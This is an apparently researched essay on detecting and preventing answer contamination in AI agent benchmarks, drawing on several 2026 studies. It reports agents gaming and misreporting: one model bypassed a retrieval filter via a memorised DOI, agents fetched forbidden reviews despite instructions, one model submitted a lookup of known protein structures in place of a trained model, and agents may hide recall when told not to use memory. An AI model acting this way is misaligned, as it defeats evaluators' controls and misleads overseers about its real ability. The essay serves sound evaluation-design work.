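Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They tested agents on six medical benchmarks and separated leaks by what the agent had retrieved:

| Type | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Links to the benchmark or to sites that host test questions | Matching web addresses against known patterns |
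| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Finding the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its answer | Asking a language model to judge the retrieved text |

Most of the results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent with a complete transcript. It found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. On the other five benchmarks, the rate was 1% to 8%.

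Wang and colleagues then modelled the chance that the agent first reaches the right answer at turn t, given that it hasn't done so before:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h₀ is the chance without a leak, and each x stands for one of the three types of leak, changing from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered that type. An explicit answer multiplied the chance by between 2.2 and 8.9, depending on the benchmark. Links to benchmark sites were associated with a lower chance on five of the six benchmarks, probably because agents search longer on hard questions and so come across more of these links. A suspicious link in the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent gained anything.

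The researchers also report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. Without those answers, its score would have fallen by about 2 points at most. The rest of the gap could exist because the other 72 questions were easier or because the detector missed some leaks. In one comparison with human labels, the detector found 83% of the explicit leaks.

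Frequent leaks may raise an agent's score only slightly if it already does well without search. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing exams, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% on the full 100 with search and 97% without.

Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed instead of the open web. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Valyu's leakage rate was 78%. This result is more relevant to benchmarks built from papers, because a good scientific search tool is designed to find the papers that contain the answers.

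The detectors also need changing for benchmarks built from recent papers. The fishing paper contains the 11.3% but not the question's wording, so searching the logs for that wording would miss an agent that found the answer there. A builder should instead search the logs for the paper's title, authors, DOI (its permanent identifier), repository address and result.

### Filtering what an agent can find

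Some tasks require web access. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* introduces SciConBench, a benchmark in which agents have to find medical studies and draw a conclusion from them. The reference answer is the conclusion of a published review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The agent needs to find the underlying studies without finding the review.

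The researchers therefore pass every search result and web page through a filter before the agent sees it. The filter removes:

- search results from Cochrane's review sites
- search results with "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review in their own title
- search results published after the target review
- web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the target review's title.

In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, half of them blocked by the filter, the filter had caught every copy of a target review. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage. The average recall of 97% implies that about two of the 75 outputs that got through contained a leak. At that rate, an agent that reads ten such outputs has a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − (73/75)¹⁰). Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a filter that works well on single pages can still let a leak through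 fairly often over a whole run.

One agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got past the filter by using a memorised DOI for a target review to request its text from Europe PMC, a database of medical papers, through the page-browsing tool. The researchers have since closed this gap. A memory probe that tested only recall of the review's conclusion could have missed the problem, because the DOI alone was enough to retrieve the text.

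The filter lowered the scores of all eight systems in the main test, which used 268 reviews published after the models' training cutoffs. F1 scores, which FIRE-Bench also uses, fell by between 0.020 and 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best system, o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 without tools, 0.382 with unfiltered search and 0.297 with filtered search, so the filter removed almost all of its gain from searching.

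The researchers attribute much of the unfiltered performance to agents retrieving the reviews, which they saw agents do even after being told not to. Some of the drop in performance with the filter may instead come from blocking useful sources, since many legitimate medical pages mention Cochrane. This is probably a minor cause, because only about five of the 75 blocked outputs checked by hand were harmless. The live leaderboard, Princeton University's *SciConBench* (2026), applies the filter to every model.

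### Choosing a defence against lookups

| Method | What it stops | What can still get through | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | All online lookups | Answers in supplied files or installed software | The item supplies everything the agent needs |
| Blocklist | Known pages and sites | Other copies, retitled preprints, news stories, database interfaces | The agent has to search, and few pages give the answer |
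| Date-limited search | Pages from after a set date | Earlier versions of the paper and pages with wrong or missing dates | The answer first became public on a known date |
| Log review | Nothing during the run, but it finds lookups afterwards | Anything the log doesn't record | Every benchmark |

The fishing item comes with its survey data, so the agent doesn't need web access and the builder should turn it off. If the agent has to install software, the builder can allow approved packages only.

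Cutting off an agent's network access doesn't stop it from copying answers from the files it has. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild AI tools for biology with network access only for installing packages. One task was to train a model that generates protein structures, using data that included 51,000 known structures. In all six of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol instead submitted a program that returned known structures. These attempts scored 90–105% of the original tool's result. The researchers exposed the shortcut by comparing the outputs with a database of known proteins, where 86–98% had a near-identical match.

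When an agent has to search, blocking one site is not enough. In Han and colleagues' experiments, blocking Hugging Face lowered total scores only modestly, far less than turning search off did. Most of the gain from searching came from elsewhere on the web, and the experiments can't show how much of that gain came from legitimate evidence.

Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages had helped, perhaps by repeating the questions. But Perplexity's date filter relies on information from each page and can miss pages without it. For a benchmark built from papers, the cutoff has to be earlier than the first public version of the target paper, which for the fishing paper is the February preprint.

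Log review alone is the weakest of these defences. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) let agents use the internet to install software but forbade them to look up the tasks or their solutions. The researchers audited the logs afterwards and found no forbidden searches. That is reassuring for those runs, but the agents on SciConBench ignored a similar instruction. Some commercial agents show only their final answer, a summary and the pages they visited, which leaves much less to review.

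If the review finds a lookup, the builder should block the source and run the item again. Deleting the affected items instead would change the mix of easy and hard items.

### Signs of recall in a transcript

An agent can use a remembered answer without leaving any trace in the search log. The transcript may still show it in several ways.

If an agent writes that the data look like those from a cold-storage trial and names the authors, it has recognised the paper, but it may not remember the result.

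A run may include a detail that the supplied material doesn't contain, which suggests a lookup or recall. For example, before opening the data, the agent might mention that the effect was smaller in villages without mains electricity. Or it might drop incomes above $400 a week without giving a reason, as the economists' published code does. The builder has to check that the data files and instruction don't reveal the detail.

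**Overlap with published code.** The agent's script repeats long stretches of the economists' script, including arbitrary variable names or comments.

The order of events also matters. If 11.3 appears before the agent has opened the survey file, it can't have come from the analysis. If the agent first gets 8.9, then tries other methods and stops at 11.3, memory may have guided it, but it may also have corrected a real mistake. The reason it gives for changing the method can help distinguish the two. The builder can check a reason like "the first version ignored the monsoon", while "this is closer to the expected value" is suspicious when nothing in the task gives an expected value.

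### Transcripts and code overlap in ReproBAIT

Muthupandiyan and colleagues looked for memorisation in both transcripts and code. Four models each tried to rebuild three tools, making three attempts per tool from the paper's abstract and three from the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and labelled the evidence of recall as clear, suggestive or absent. It was told to label evidence as clear only if there were several accurate, non-obvious details, and to ignore the tool's name, standard design choices and anything in the supplied material.

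The researchers then measured how much of each agent's code exactly matched the original code in stretches of at least 25 tokens. The overlap column below gives the highest average for any model in either condition.

| Tool | First public | Clear | Suggestive | No evidence | Highest average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN (designs protein sequences) | October 2022 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 6.3% |
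| RFdiffusion3 (generates protein structures) | September 2025 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0.3% |
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | Withheld | 0 | 3 | 21 | No public code |

All seven clear cases and most of the overlap involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three tools and the one other researchers have copied most. Muthupandiyan and colleagues see this as moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and little evidence for the other two. The pattern fits the link between repetition and recall, but three tools are too few to separate the effect of age from that of popularity or difficulty. Agents mostly failed to rebuild RFdiffusion3, so their code was less likely to resemble the original.

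The suggestive labels look much less reliable. Qwen3.8-2.4T received 12 of the 17, including all seven for RFdiffusion3 and the closed-source tool. Yet its code hardly overlapped with the originals, and it had the lowest scores on ProteinMPNN. Qwen may have memorised the substance of the papers but not the code, or its writing style may have influenced the judge.

Labels were also slightly more common when agents had the full paper (14 of 36 attempts) than when they had only the abstract (10 of 36). The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the judge may sometimes have mistaken details from the supplied paper for recalled ones.

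The overlap also doesn't show that copying produced the good results. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overlap, 6.3%, when it worked from the abstract, and its versions of ProteinMPNN averaged 101% of the original's score. With the full paper, the overlap was only 1.6% and the average score was 110%. Each condition had three attempts, so these averages are rough, but the model clearly didn't need to copy more code to do better.

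A builder who uses code overlap to detect recall should measure how much overlap occurs without it. Two programs that load the same data with the same library can share 25 tokens by convention. Running the agents on a few papers newer than their training data would show how often this happens. Low overlap doesn't rule out recall, because an agent can implement a remembered method with different code.

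The judge needs checking too, since it was a weaker model reading long transcripts by stronger ones. A person could read 20 flagged and 20 unflagged transcripts without seeing the judge's labels. If the judge is wrong about half of the flagged ones, the builder can't treat its count as an estimate of how often the agents recalled answers.

### Contamination checks in CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues test whether agents can find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. A program checks every solution, so there is little doubt about whether it works. It is harder to tell where a solution came from, because 49 of the 191 schemes already have practical breaks in the published literature. The five main models each solved between 32 and 42 of these 49.

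The researchers audited the transcripts of the successful runs. About 78% of each model's successes exploited a flaw in the scheme's design, and the rest relied on bugs in the supplied code. This breakdown doesn't show whether the agent remembered the weakness. The Claude models often named published work on a scheme, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely did.

An agent can name a known solution without using it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised a scheme and recalled the textbook solution, then solved the task another way. A builder who counted every named paper as contamination would have misclassified that run.

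**Supplying the published solution.** The researchers next gave three models a document describing the known break, usually the original paper. If an agent improves when it has the document, knowing the published solution helps with the task.

| Model | Solved without the document | Solved with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
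| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 of 49 | 44 of 49 |

Fluri and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying out a solution rather than knowing it. That is plausible, since the models often identified the right weakness and then ran out of time. But a model that had already memorised the paper would also gain little from being given a copy. The small gains for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore mean that the models remembered the paper, that knowing its solution was of little use to them, or both.

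The agents also never opened the document in nearly half of the tasks they solved in this condition. In one run, Sonnet 5 decided that the document was a leaked solution and avoided it. So the table shows the effect of making the document available, and the effect of reading it could be larger. A builder who repeats this test should put the paper's text in the prompt and say that the agent may use it.

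The scheme AIMer serves as a control because an efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after every training cutoff that the developers disclosed (January 2026 or earlier). The researchers gave six models five versions of the task, from easy to very hard. The models succeeded in 6 of the 30 model-version combinations, always with a more elementary method than the paper's. None reproduced the paper's central method, even on the easier versions, where it would have been the most efficient solution.

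Fluri and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models hadn't seen the paper. Their case is stronger because Claude Opus 4.8 did reproduce a distinctive published method elsewhere. It recognised an older scheme, named a solution from 2019 and rebuilt it in full. But the newer method may be harder to carry out, so its absence doesn't prove that no model knew of it.

Four of the six models came out after the AIMer paper and could have learned from it, since a stated cutoff doesn't always cover post-training. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, can't have learned from it. They produced three of the six successes, which suggests that models didn't need to have seen the paper to succeed. But one control scheme isn't enough to determine how many of the 49 solutions the models remembered. For that, a benchmark builder would need a group of newer tasks about as difficult as the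 older ones.

### When the prompt forbids recall

The CryptanalysisBench prompt told agents to work from first principles and not to try to recall a solution from training. Some transcripts show the effect of this instruction. On two schemes, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code".

The remark suggests that the model knew a published solution existed, and it may have known the solution itself. The remark doesn't show that the model worked without that knowledge. A model can't forget something on request, and the memory may still influence which part of the code it examines first. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may lead agents to present recalled solutions as new derivations, which would overstate how many successes were independent.

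Telling agents not to answer from memory creates a serious problem for transcript audits. These audits depend on agents writing down what they remember, and the instruction gives them a reason to leave it out. The transcript then looks cleaner whether or not the agent relied on memory.

The same problem may affect ReproBAIT. Its example prompt for attempts based on the abstract told agents not to access or use the rest of the paper. An agent could reasonably take that to include anything it remembered, which would give it a reason to hide what it knew, although Muthupandiyan and colleagues argue that their agents had no such incentive. The instruction might also help to explain why the judge flagged fewer of the attempts based on the abstract.

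A builder should leave such instructions out and ask the agent to mention any relevant paper or result it knows. The builder can measure the effect by running the same items with each prompt. If agents name the source paper in 12 of 50 runs with the neutral prompt and in 3 of 50 with the prohibition, but score the same in both, the prohibition has probably hidden recall without preventing it.

### Whether a low score makes contamination harmless

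*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to defeat defences that protect image classifiers from deliberately altered images. Researchers had already published successful attacks on some of these defences, so a model could have learned them in training. Carlini and colleagues argued that this was not a major concern "at the moment", because the best agent defeated only 21% of the 51 real-world implementations and adding the published attack paper to the prompt didn't significantly improve the success rate.

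An agent that succeeds on 21% of tasks with possible help from memory would be unlikely to do better without it, so contamination doesn't undermine the claim that these agents were bad at the task.

A low total score limits how many points memorisation can add, but those points could still be a large share of the total and distort comparisons between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defeated 11 of the real-world implementations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 6. If five of the 11 successes had come from memory and none of the 6 had, the two models would have found the same number of attacks themselves.

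A low score limits how much recall could have contributed, but that limit also loosens as scores rise. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published in conference proceedings, Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real-world defences and a combination of agents defeated 37%. On the 49 schemes with published breaks in CryptanalysisBench, the 2026 models scored 65–86%. Recall could explain a large part of scores this high.

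The second reason has weakened too. Carlini and colleagues suggested that models in early 2025 were not capable enough to make full use of an attack paper. By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was solving nine more cryptographic tasks when the published solution was available, a gain of 18 percentage points. The two benchmarks test different skills, so this doesn't measure progress on image defences, but it does show that a builder can't assume a newer model will fail to use a published solution.

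A builder should therefore repeat the test with each new model and include papers from after its training cutoff. Suppose that supplying the paper raises a model's score by 15 points on the newer papers but by only 3 points on older ones of similar difficulty. The larger gain shows that the information is useful, and the smaller gain is probably because the model already had some of it for the older papers. The comparison works only if both scores start well below 100%, because a model that already solves 95% of the older items has little room to improve.
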